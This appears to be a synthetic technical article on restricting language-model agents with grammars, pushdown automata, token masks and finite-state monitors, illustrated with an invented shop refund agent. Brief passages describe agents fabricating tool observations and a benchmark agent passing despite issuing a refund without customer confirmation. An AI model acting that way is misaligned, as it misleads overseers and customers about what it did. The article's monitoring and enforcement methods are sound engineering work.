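# Constraining Language-Model Agents with Grammars, Pushdown Automata and Finite-State Monitors

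## Background: agents, grammars and automata

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, the program finds and carries out any tool requests in it and returns the results, and the model writes again. Because the model writes freely, it can put a request in a broken format or make a well-formed request at the wrong time. To address this, a developer can specify the allowed sequences with a grammar (a set of rewriting rules) or an automaton (an abstract machine that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it), and a program outside the model can enforce that specification. These formal tools date from the linguistics and computer science of the 1950s and 1960s.

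### How a model becomes an agent

A language model produces one token at a time. A token is a fixed string of characters, often a word or a fragment of one, and the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of them. The vocabulary of the Llama 3.1 models has about 128,000, according to Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, which describes software for keeping model output to a grammar. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a score z, called a logit, from all the text so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

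pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A sampler then draws one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation repeats. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability of being drawn at each step, including tokens that would break the format, unless the sampler excludes the least likely ones.

The model only writes text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) divides the program around it into a runtime and a tool runner. The runtime searches the model's output for tool calls, which are structured requests containing a tool's name and arguments. The tool runner stores the tools' state, such as a shop's database, and uses each call and the current state to produce an output and a new state. The runtime then adds the call and its output to the model's next input. The trace is the ordered record of these steps.

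A shop's customer-service agent might have four tools: `find_user` looks up the customer, `get_order` reads an order, `refund` pays money back and `notify` sends the customer a confirmation. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, a proper run calls all four tools in that order. This invented example resembles the retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent with order-handling tools serves a simulated customer under a written policy.

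Developers often rely on the prompt alone to make an agent respect such an order. For example, the agent's prompt in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark in the same line, tells the model to send a message or make a tool call but never both in one turn, to follow the policy, and to write only valid JSON (a common text format for structured data, built from nested braces and brackets). But a prompt doesn't restrict which tokens the sampler can choose. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) points out that the model generates tool calls token by token like any other text, so their structure isn't strictly guaranteed.

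Small error rates add up over a long run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) puts the length of an agent's task at tens to hundreds of steps. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. A better prompt can improve the accuracy of each step, but an automaton can make disallowed steps impossible, which is most of its appeal.

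### Languages and finite-state machines

Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) defined a language as a finite or infinite set of sentences, each of finite length and built from a finite alphabet. Chomsky had English in mind, but the alphabet can be any finite set of symbols, such as characters, tokens, or the names of the four shop tools. A complete sequence that belongs to the language is called an accepted sequence.

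A finite-state machine is a simple device that accepts or rejects sequences of symbols. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2022) gives the standard definition, which has five parts (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F): a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, a start state q₀, and a set of accept states F. The machine starts in q₀, applies δ once for each symbol, and accepts the sequence if it ends in a state in F. Its current state is its only memory, so it cannot distinguish between two histories that lead to the same state. A language is regular if some finite-state machine recognises it, meaning that the machine accepts every sequence in the language and no others.

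Suppose the shop's rule is to find the customer first, then read one or more orders, then make at most one refund, and follow any refund with a notification. A finite automaton with five states can express this rule.

| State | Allowed next calls | Can the run end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `find_user` → Identified | no |
| Identified | `get_order` → Order read | no |
| Order read | `get_order` → Order read; `refund` → Refunded | yes |
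| Refunded | `notify` → Notified | no |
| Notified | none | yes |

Any call missing from a row leads to a sixth state, a non-accepting sink that the machine cannot leave. The machine therefore rejects `find_user`, `refund` at the second call. It does not accept `find_user`, `get_order`, `refund` either, because the agent has not yet told the customer anything, but this sequence is a viable prefix, meaning an unfinished sequence that can still be extended into an accepted one.

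If the program also stops every run after four calls, the table still allows the sequence `find_user`, `get_order`, `get_order`, `refund`, but no call is left for `notify`. This is a dead end, a point from which no allowed continuation reaches an accepted sequence. A checker that looks only at the next call in the table would allow all four calls, and the run would reach the dead end with the refund already paid.

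### Nesting, and why it takes a stack

A finite-state machine is enough to check the order of the shop's calls, but not the JSON in which the agent writes each call. A `refund` call may contain a list of items, each item may contain its own list, and every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket.

A context-free grammar can describe nesting of any depth. It has terminals (symbols that stay), nonterminals (symbols that rules replace), one nonterminal as the start symbol, and productions, each of which replaces a single nonterminal by a string whatever stands around it. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Formal-LLM*, a system that holds an agent's plans to a grammar, introduce the idea with a tiny example:

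S → ε | aSb

The bar separates two rules, and ε is the empty string, so S becomes either nothing or aSb. Applying the longer rule twice and then the empty one gives S → aSb → aaSbb → aabb. The language consists of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, these strings are the simplest form of nesting.

The machine that matches such grammars is the pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. In the MIT lecture *Pushdown Automata, Conversion of CFG to PDA and Reverse Conversion*, Sipser compares the stack to the spring-loaded pile of plates in a cafeteria. The stack has no size limit, but the machine can only push a symbol onto the top or pop the top one off.

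Li and colleagues build a three-state automaton for this grammar. In q₀ it reads a's and pushes an S for each one. With an S on top of the stack, it may switch to q₁ without reading anything. In q₁ it reads b's and pops an S for each one. A symbol Z marks the bottom of the stack, and when Z is back on top in q₁, the machine may move to q₂, the accept state. The machine makes the same moves on the first four symbols of aabb and aabbb.

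| Move | State | Stack (top at left) | Unread part of aabb | Unread part of aabbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | q₀ | Z | aabb | aabbb |
| read a, push S | q₀ | SZ | abb | abbb |
| read a, push S | q₀ | SSZ | bb | bbb |
| switch to q₁, read nothing | q₁ | SSZ | bb | bbb |
| read b, pop S | q₁ | SZ | b | bb |
| read b, pop S | q₁ | Z | (none) | b |

From the last row, the machine moves to q₂. It accepts aabb because the input is finished. For aabbb, one b remains and there is no S left to pop. Moving to q₂ doesn't help, because an accept state counts only at the end of the input. Switching to q₁ after the first a also fails, because the next symbol is an a and q₁ reads only b's. A pushdown automaton may have several possible moves at a given step, and it accepts if at least one path succeeds. The machine rejects aabbb because no path does.

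Adding states lets a finite-state machine do this to a greater depth, but no finite number of states is enough for unlimited depth. Suppose a machine with k states recognised the language. There are k + 1 strings consisting of zero to k a's, which is more than the number of states, so two of them, with i and j a's, must leave the machine in the same state. From there it treats both alike. Since it must accept i a's followed by i b's, it also accepts j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the language.

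A finite-state machine can match nested pairs if their depth has a fixed limit. To match up to d pairs of a and b, it needs only 2d + 1 states and a sink. Two kinds of bracket require many more states, because the machine must track which kinds are open and in what order. Chomsky's short note *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (1956) shows that mirror-image strings with m nested dependencies require at least 2ᵐ states. The same count applies to JSON, which has braces and square brackets, so twenty levels of nesting require more than a million states, while a stack needs only twenty entries. At four levels the bound is only sixteen, and a finite-state machine remains practical. It is also simpler and more efficient to apply while a model generates text, as *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) notes, so a stack is worth using only where the structure really nests.

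Every context-free grammar has an equivalent pushdown automaton, and every pushdown automaton has an equivalent grammar. Agent systems use the conversion from grammar to automaton that Sipser teaches. The automaton starts with S on its stack. When a nonterminal is on top, the automaton replaces it with the right-hand side of one of its rules. When a terminal is on top, it must match the next input symbol, and the automaton pops it. On aabb, the stack goes from S to aSb, then to Sb once the first a has matched, then to aSbb, Sbb and bb, and is finally empty. The stack always holds what must still come, so a program can use it to work out how a half-written sequence may continue.

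### Where a constraint can act

For the refund agent, there are at least four places to put such a machine, and they differ mainly in the machine's alphabet.

While the agent writes a single call, the symbols are tokens. Once the model has opened the field for the tool's name, only tokens that begin one of the four names keep the output a viable prefix. The program can use a token mask to set the probability of all other tokens to zero, so the call will name a real tool. But a grammar for the format of one call doesn't check which calls came before it, so the agent's first call can still be a correctly formatted `refund`. Masking also requires access to the model's probabilities, which Li and colleagues give as a reason it hardly works with closed models.

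Their own system treats each whole plan step as a symbol. It tracks the automaton's state and describes the task, the progress so far and the feasible choices in the prompt. In the state "Order read", the refund agent could choose to read another order, refund, or finish.

Many agents also label their text as Thought, Action or Observation, following a pattern called ReAct that alternates reasoning with tool use. A small automaton with these labels as its alphabet can require that an Observation follow an Action and come from the tool, so that the agent cannot make up the contents of an order it never read.

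The last place is between the runtime and the tool runner, where a monitor receives each call before it runs. A monitor is a program that checks the agent's steps against the specification as they occur. An event mapping first translates the raw call, with its order number and amount, into a symbol such as `refund`. If the agent has found the customer but has not read an order, the monitor blocks the refund. The mapping deserves as much care as the automaton. The table above has no order numbers, so an agent that reads one order and refunds another passes the check.

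Developers combine these placements or pick the one that suits the fault they worry about. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) lists earlier uses of finite-state machines to enforce valid JSON and to organise multi-step workflows. It instead uses one to control when a research assistant checks a question's relevance, estimates its own confidence, splits up the query, retrieves sources and answers.

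### Preventing, repairing, detecting

A constraint can prevent a bad sequence, repair it, or detect it after the run ends. A token mask prevents bad sequences by giving forbidden tokens zero probability. A monitor that blocks a premature refund is also preventive, but it works on actions rather than tokens. The model can still write the bad call, but the monitor stops the call from running.

Repair has the model correct a faulty output after producing it. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system of agents for computational simulation, uses one state to generate modelling operations and the next to verify them. If the check fails, a refinement state revises the operations and sends them back for verification. The system commits the step only after the check passes. For the refund agent, a monitor would return the message "read the order first" and let the model try again. Each attempt requires another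 call to the model, and nothing ensures that the next attempt will be better. Repair also has to happen before the step takes effect, because rewriting the text of a refund afterwards does not recover the money.

Detection cannot prevent violations in the run it checks, but it can measure conformance, the share of runs whose trace satisfies the specification, whether or not the task succeeded. Conformance and task success can differ. For example, *τ-bench* counts a run as successful if the agent made the right changes to the database and gave the customer the required information. According to its documentation, an agent could pass this test after returning an order without the customer's explicit confirmation, a policy violation that only a check of the trace would reveal.

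Such a check works only if someone has written the specification. *Automata from Agent Traces* instead reconstructs a finite-state machine from recorded runs to predict an agent's next step and its failures. The paper tests this approach on twelve public datasets. The resulting machine describes what agents did in both good and bad runs, so a developer would still have to decide which of its paths to allow.

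## Masking tokens with a grammar during decoding

A constraint acts most directly inside the sampler, because a token that the sampler cannot draw never reaches the output. Researchers call this constrained decoding, or grammar-constrained decoding when the specification is a grammar. Before the model writes anything, a program converts the grammar into an automaton. It then repeats six steps for every token:

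1. Take the automaton's current state, including its stack if it has one.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, check whether the text would still be a viable prefix with that token added. The answers form the token mask.
3. Set the logit of every forbidden token to −∞.
4. Apply the softmax function. Because exp(−∞) is zero, the forbidden tokens get probability zero, and the others scale up until they sum to one.
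5. Draw a token.
6. Feed the token's characters to the automaton, which moves to its next state, and start again.

The token that ends the output is legal only if the automaton could accept at that point. If p(x | prefix) is the model's probability for token x and V is the set of legal tokens, the masked sampler draws from

q(x | prefix) = p(x | prefix) / Σₜ∈V p(t | prefix) for x in V, and 0 for every other token.

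Masking doesn't change the model's weights. Dong and colleagues note that, within a single step, it also preserves the relative probabilities of the legal tokens, so if one legal token was twice as likely as another before masking, it still is afterward.

### One step of a refund call

Suppose the refund agent writes each call as a JSON object with a `name` and `arguments`, and the grammar lists the four tool names. The agent has read the order for the broken lamp and written `{"name": "` so far. The probabilities below are invented.

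| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.50 | yes | 0.71 |
| `return` | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| `ref` | 0.10 | yes | 0.14 |
| `get` | 0.10 | yes | 0.14 |
| illegal tokens of all other kinds | 0.10 | no | 0 |

Other legal tokens, such as `find` and `notify`, are too improbable here to matter. The probabilities of the legal tokens in the table add up to 0.70, so the program divides each by 0.70. The shop has no tool called `return`, but the name is plausible, and without the mask the model would start one call in five with it.

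If the sampler draws `ref`, the only tool name the automaton can still accept is `refund`, so the next mask allows only tokens that continue it, such as `u` or `und`. Later, in the arguments, the grammar can require the amount to be a number, but the model still determines which number.

Dong and colleagues measured how masking affects syntax, using Llama 3.1 8B and a dataset of function calls. The share of syntactically correct outputs was 62% without a mask and 100% with their engine, XGrammar. Typical errors without the mask were explanations around the JSON and values of the wrong type. The test didn't check whether the model chose the right function or arguments.

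### Why tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

The second step of the loop is the difficult one. The terminals of a practical grammar are units such as a quoted string, a number or a comma, while a model's tokens come from a vocabulary fitted to ordinary text. One terminal may take several tokens, and one token may cover several terminals. For example, the token `"},` closes a string, closes an object and adds the comma before the next item.

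*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the first case using SynCode, an engine that, like a compiler, has a lexer that groups characters into terminals and a parser that checks the order of the terminals against the grammar. In the paper's example, the model is writing the formula `(bvand s t)`, which applies an operator to two inputs. After the model has written `(`, `b` and `v`, the parser's state has not changed since the opening parenthesis, because no operator is complete. The lexer, however, has narrowed the possible operators to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. SynCode needs both the parser's state and the lexer's state to compute the mask.

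When a token covers several terminals, the engine has to follow it character by character across each boundary. Doing this at every step for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is slow. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a plain pushdown automaton that checked the whole vocabulary took about 66 milliseconds per mask, roughly ten times as long as Llama 3.1 8B takes to produce a token on an H100 GPU. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that earlier engines take over a second per token if they match tokens to terminals during generation, or over thirty minutes if they prepare the tables beforehand. Half an hour of preparation may be acceptable for a format that never changes, but not for an agent that gets a different set of tools with each request.

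### Computing most of the mask in advance

Outlines, an open-source library by Willard and Louf (2023), uses an index over the states of a finite-state machine. For each state, it runs every token through the machine one character at a time and stores the tokens whose characters all have valid transitions, along with the states they lead to. During generation, it only looks up the current state. For the shop's tool names, the entry for the start state contains `refund`, `ref` and `get`, and the entry for the state after `ref` contains `und`.

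This works for many tool calls, because a program can convert a JSON schema (a description of the fields and types an object must have) into a regular expression if the schema limits nesting. Unlimited nesting allows infinitely many possible stacks, so no table can have a row for each. For grammars with unlimited nesting, Outlines uses a lexer and a parser with a cache. According to Dong and colleagues, the cache considers only the most recent terminal, which can lead to wrong decisions about tokens that span several terminals.

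SynCode, by Ugare and colleagues (2024), precomputes token masks in a table that does not depend on the parser's stack. This table, called the mask store, has an entry for each combination of a lexer state and a short sequence of terminals that might come next. At each step, the parser uses its stack to list the sequences that the grammar allows, and SynCode looks up their masks and takes the union. This handles tokens that span several terminals, but SynCode must process the entire vocabulary offline, and Dong and colleagues describe the preprocessing as substantial.

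The XGrammar engine sorts tokens by whether their legality depends on the whole stack. Suppose the refund agent is writing a string in a list of items. A token made only of letters stays inside the string, so it is legal whatever surrounds the string. The token `"]` ends the string and closes the list, which is legal here but would be illegal if the string were a field of an object. XGrammar calls the first token context-independent and the second context-dependent. It computes the legality of context-independent tokens in advance for each position in the grammar. During generation, it looks up those results using the position at the top of the stack and runs the full automaton only on the context-dependent tokens.

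With a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens were context-dependent. XGrammar reduces this number further by working out in advance what could follow the end of each grammar rule anywhere in the grammar. For example, a token that ends a string and continues with a letter fits nowhere in JSON, so the engine can reject it without looking at the stack. This check left 120 context-dependent tokens. Together with the stored masks and changes to the automaton's structure, it cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018 milliseconds, and most of the gain came from the stored masks. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, and the two synchronize just before sampling.

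Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) eliminate the context-dependent tokens in *Pre3*. Their engine starts from an LR(1) grammar, whose strings a parser can read from left to right without backtracking by looking one symbol ahead. Most formats that developers impose on models, including JSON, have such a grammar. An LR(1) grammar has an equivalent deterministic pushdown automaton, which never has more than one possible move.

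Each transition in Pre3's automaton specifies the symbol it reads, the stack contents it requires and the change it makes to the stack. After the end of a string, one transition might read `]` if the stack shows that the string is inside a list, and another might read `}` if it is inside an object. The engine can test these conditions in parallel, and at most one will hold. Finishing a string may also finish an item and then the list around it, and Pre3 combines such a chain of steps into one transition. Recursive rules would produce infinitely many chains, so the algorithm finds the loops in the automaton and removes each completed loop from the stack. Preparing a complex JSON grammar takes three to five seconds, and the result is reusable.

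### Measured speeds

XGrammar took under 40 microseconds per token to compute masks for JSON with Llama 3.1 8B, and under 200 microseconds for XML and a simplified Python, on a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X and an RTX 4090. Dong and colleagues compared it with Outlines, lm-format-enforcer and llama.cpp's grammar engine. XGrammar was up to three times as fast as the best of them on JSON schemas and over a hundred times as fast on context-free grammars.

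They also measured the total time per output token, which matters more to users. In the serving program MLC-LLM, turning XGrammar on raised this time from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request, and from 9.0 to 9.2 for sixteen requests at once. In another serving program, SGLang, the same model took 6.8 milliseconds per token with XGrammar and 44.2 with Outlines.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger overhead for XGrammar. They ran Llama 3 8B on two H800 GPUs and measured the time per step in milliseconds.

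| Requests at once | No constraint | XGrammar | Pre3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.4 | 15.2 | 11.8 |
| 128 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 45.3 |
| 512 | 92.2 | 147.6 | 104.5 |

With 512 requests, XGrammar took 60% longer than unconstrained generation, and Pre3 took 13% longer. (The paper gives XGrammar's overhead as 37.5%, which is a share of the constrained time.) Pre3's advantage over XGrammar shrinks with a larger model. For Llama 2 70B on four H800s, Pre3 took only 2 to 12% less time.

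With sixteen requests, one paper's figures imply that XGrammar adds an overhead of 2% and the other's imply 33%, so the number of requests cannot fully explain why the papers disagree. XGrammar's developers designed it together with the serving programs they tested, while Chen and colleagues used LightLLM. The difference may therefore come from how well each program overlaps the mask computation with the GPU's work. A developer who runs one agent at a time can probably ignore the overhead, but a provider that handles hundreds of requests together should measure it on its own system.

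### Legal outputs with the wrong probabilities

Masking can also change which legal output the model is likely to produce, because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a legal output, not how likely the model is to produce one after choosing that token.

Suppose the `refund` call has a field for the reason, and the schema allows only two codes, `item_missing` and `damaged`. The customer's lamp arrived broken, and the model's most probable answer is `item_broken`, which the schema doesn't allow. For the first token, the model gives `item` a probability of 0.6 and `damaged` a probability of 0.4. After `item`, the only legal token is `_missing`, which has probability 0.1. After `damaged`, the only legal token is the closing quotation mark, which has probability 0.9. Assume for simplicity that every later token has probability 1.

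Both first tokens are viable, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If the sampler draws `item`, the next mask raises the probability of `_missing` from 0.1 to 1. The agent therefore reports the broken lamp as missing in 60% of its calls.

An alternative is to let the model write freely and discard every illegal output. The model would write `item_missing` in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of attempts and `damaged` in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Of the 42% of attempts that are legal, only 6/42, or 14%, are `item_missing`. The remaining outputs follow the model's own distribution conditioned on legality, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two legal outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to preserve this ratio and so avoid the distortion that masking causes.

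A formula in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), which follows from Bayes' rule, gives the exact probabilities for sampling one token at a time. Let h(prefix) be the probability that the model, writing freely from that prefix, ends up with a legal output. Then

p(v | prefix, legal) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix).

In the example, h is 0.1 after `item`, 0.9 after `damaged` and 0.42 at the start, so `item` should have a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.42 = 0.14. Ordinary masking in effect sets h to 1 for every legal token, however unlikely a legal ending is after that token.

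Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and every five-digit binary string beginning with 1. With the mask on, 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because once the sampler has drawn a 0, it can only produce 00000.

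The distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes. If nearly everything the model would write is legal, h is close to 1 throughout and masking changes little. Listing the two reason codes in the refund agent's prompt therefore helps, even though the grammar already enforces them. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded experiments in which a mask enforced a format that the prompt had not mentioned, because the outputs were incoherent.

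*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models under a constraint sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, even with simple JSON schemas, and that smaller models do so more often. The grammar may allow any number of items in a list, for instance, so a model can keep adding the same item until the output reaches a length limit. Penalising repeated tokens can break the loop, but the paper notes that this doesn't correct the distorted distribution behind it.

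### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Rejection sampling, which discards illegal outputs and tries again, gives exactly the right distribution. However, it discards 58% of the attempts in the example, and can discard nearly all of them when the grammar is strict and the output is long. (A monitor that blocks a forbidden tool call and has the model generate a replacement does something similar for whole calls.) Calculating h exactly is also impractical, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

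Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling legal outputs in their correct proportions. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates h from earlier samples. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every viable prefix, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates based on how much probability the masks removed along the way.

Suppose the algorithm's first output for the broken lamp is `item_missing`. The mask after `item` removed 0.9 of the probability, so the estimate for `item` falls from 1 to 0.1. On the next attempt, `item` has a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and `damaged` has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the probability of `item` is 13%. Once the algorithm has also sampled `damaged`, it lowers the estimate for `damaged` to 0.9, and the probability of `item` reaches the correct 14%. Every output is legal, even while the estimates are too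 high. The paper proves that the estimates never fall below the true values and shows that, with enough samples, they converge on them.

The method is less useful for agents because its first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, and agents usually need only one tool call per prompt. By the next call, the trace has grown, the model's probabilities have changed, and the earlier estimates no longer apply. The method is better suited to generating many samples from one prompt, such as candidate programs.

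Even there, ASAp can be slow. Özgü and colleagues tested it with Mistral 7B on fourteen grammars for bit-vector formulas. They measured the distance from the correct distribution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On average, ordinary masking with SynCode had a divergence of 0.16 and took 3.0 seconds per output. ASAp is supposed to correct the distribution that masking produces, but with a limit of 100 samples per grammar it had a higher divergence, 0.35, and took 16.6 seconds. So 100 samples can be far too few, which is consistent with the convergence result. With a full SQL grammar, a single ASAp sample took about 84 minutes.

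*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in exchange for much less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a target distribution by repeatedly proposing changes to a sample and accepting or rejecting each one. In a small comparison by Özgü and colleagues, this method took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as their own, SHIM.

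SHIM learns an estimate of h before generation starts. For each grammar, its developers sampled 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask and recorded which were legal. They used these to train a small classifier that predicts legality from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to each legal token's logit. On the bit-vector grammars, the simpler version had an average divergence of 0.04 and took 2.5 seconds, slightly less time than masking alone, probably because it avoids choices that force long endings.

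The results on four SQL queries were mixed. On one query, which combined two tables, ordinary masking came closest to the correct distribution. SHIM requires new training data for each grammar and model, which would be manageable for an agent with a fixed set of tools. But an agent's prompts change between conversations, and these tests did not cover tool calls.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

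In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam and colleagues (2024) reported that models answered less accurately when they had to use a structured format, and attributed the drop to a decline in reasoning. The result started a dispute over the cause. The mask may push the model towards worse answers, as in the lamp example, the instruction to use a format may itself reduce accuracy, or the format may leave the model no room to work out the answer.

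Lee and colleagues separated the first two explanations by comparing free answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format, then turning on a mask while keeping the prompt the same. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

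For the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 56% to 92%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free answers. Most of the loss therefore occurred before any token was masked, which suggests that even perfect grammar-aligned decoding could recover only a small part of it.

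The lost accuracy seems strongly related to answer length. Of the structured answers, 71% were shorter than the model's free answer to the same question. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, with or without a mask. A model that uses fewer tokens to work out an answer is more likely to get it wrong, which supports the third explanation.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives that explanation a theoretical basis. If a grammar allows only the answers "yes" and "no", the model has to decide with its first token, after one pass through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that a circuit of fixed depth, built from threshold gates, can simulate such a pass. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Most theorists believe that it excludes the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network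 of one-way links. If they are right, no model can solve this problem for all networks when it has to answer immediately. A suitable model can solve it if it may write intermediate steps first, because each new token adds another pass and the text serves as memory.

The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs, such as a choice among four tool names. It doesn't cover a tool call with a free-text field. The positive half of the argument shows only that suitable weights exist, not that any trained model has them. If the shop's policy requires several comparisons before a refund, the refund agent should make them before it has to write the tool's name.

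CRANE addresses this by letting the model write free text before the constrained part. If G is the grammar for the answer and R is the grammar for the reasoning, the larger grammar is R G. The program applies the mask only between an opening marker and a closing marker, both written by the model. The prompt includes instructions to use the markers, with examples.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems whose answers are formulas. A solver checked whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of their nine models.

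| Model | Free, no reasoning | Masked, no reasoning | Free, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns are nearly the same, apart from a gain for Llama. Across all nine models, masking never lowered the score by more than one point when the model answered without reasoning. Reasoning before the answer helped most models, and CRANE improved on free reasoning for every model, partly because fewer formulas had syntax errors. So on this test, the mask does little harm as long as the model can still reason before answering.

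A second test, FOLIO, supports the same conclusion. The model translates arguments from English into formal logic, and the grammar allows reasoning in comments. Llama 3.1 8B got 32% correct with free reasoning, 39% when everything was masked, including comments, and 46% with CRANE. Masking also raised the share of its translations that were valid input for the logic solver from 57% to about 86%. A grammar is most likely to help where broken syntax is the main reason for wrong answers.

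### Reasoning models

The last three models in the table were trained to write out their reasoning, which often takes thousands of tokens, but the experiment stopped every output after 600. Lee and colleagues offer a better test because they ran their open-weight models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer.

With thinking off, requiring a format lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by an average of 5 points in science, 8 in mathematics and 11 on the logic puzzles. With thinking on, it scored 1 or 2 points higher with a required format than without one on all three. Across the six models, thinking significantly raised scores in 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered them in 11. The hidden thinking text was about as long with a required format as without one, so the format seems to have affected only the visible answer.

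They also tried a slower method, in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the format in a second call. This improved 42 combinations and worsened only two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* achieves a similar recovery in one pass by letting the model reason freely until a trigger turns on the mask.

Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average when a format was required, even with thinking off and a JSON mask on. The older GPT-5 nano did lose accuracy. These results suggest that training can remove the problem, but four models from three companies is a small sample, and nobody outside those companies can tell what made the difference. The risk remains for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which covers models under 3 billion parameters, warns more about wrong answers in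 a valid schema than about invalid JSON.

None of this directly measures agents. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where a call must have the right format to be correct. A refund call with a missing order number fails, however good the reasoning behind it. The case for masking is therefore stronger for tool calls than for answers to mathematics problems.

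### Free reasoning, constrained calls

These results suggest masking tokens only in the refund agent's tool calls and leaving its reasoning unconstrained. The agent can compare the order with the policy in ordinary text. When the agent writes the marker that opens a tool call, the program turns on the grammar for that call, then turns it off at the closing marker.

This weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the mask applies only after the opening marker, and the model may omit the marker or write something like a call in ordinary text. On GSM-Symbolic, 88% of QwQ-32B's outputs under CRANE contained a valid formula, compared with 91% when the mask applied from the start. The runtime therefore still has to handle outputs without a usable call.

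Developers using a commercial model depend on the provider's constrained mode, and its quality can vary by format. GPT-5.4 nano did about as well with a JSON mask as without one, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points under an XML mask. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. These outputs could all pass a syntax check. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON. A developer who needs another format should therefore test the accuracy of the answers as well as their syntax.

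## Building plans with a pushdown automaton

A token mask can ensure that every tool call is well formed, but a plan still fails if one tool's output doesn't fit the next tool's input. A colorization tool, for example, needs an image and fails if it receives a sentence. Formal-LLM (Li et al.) prevents such mismatches by applying the grammar to whole plan steps. Before any tool runs, the model builds the plan by choosing each step from a list of options that a pushdown automaton computes. Because the model only chooses from the listed options, the method also works with closed models.

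### A grammar for typed tools

Li and colleagues tested the system mainly on OpenAGI, a benchmark whose tasks, such as restoring a damaged photo and then captioning it in German, require combining several specialised models. The benchmark has 15 tools, which the grammar groups by the data they take and produce.

| Group | Input → output | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | image → image | colorization (a₁), super-resolution (a₂), denoising (a₃), deblurring (a₄) |
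| B | image → text | classification (b₁), object detection (b₂), captioning (b₃) |
| C | text → image | text-to-image generation (c₁) |
| D | text → text | sentiment analysis (d₁), summarization (d₂), translation (d₃), filling in missing words (d₄), text generation (d₅) |
| E | image and text → text | visual question answering (e₁) |
| F | two texts → text | question answering (f₁) |

The grammar uses the nonterminal I where the plan needs an image and T where it needs a text:

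I → A I | C T

T → B I | D T | E I T | F T T

Further rules replace each group letter with one of its tools, for example B → b₁ | b₂ | b₃. Under the rules for I, the plan can get an image by applying an image-to-image tool to another image or a text-to-image tool to a text. Each tool is written before its inputs, which is called prefix notation. This notation needs no brackets because every tool has a fixed number of inputs.

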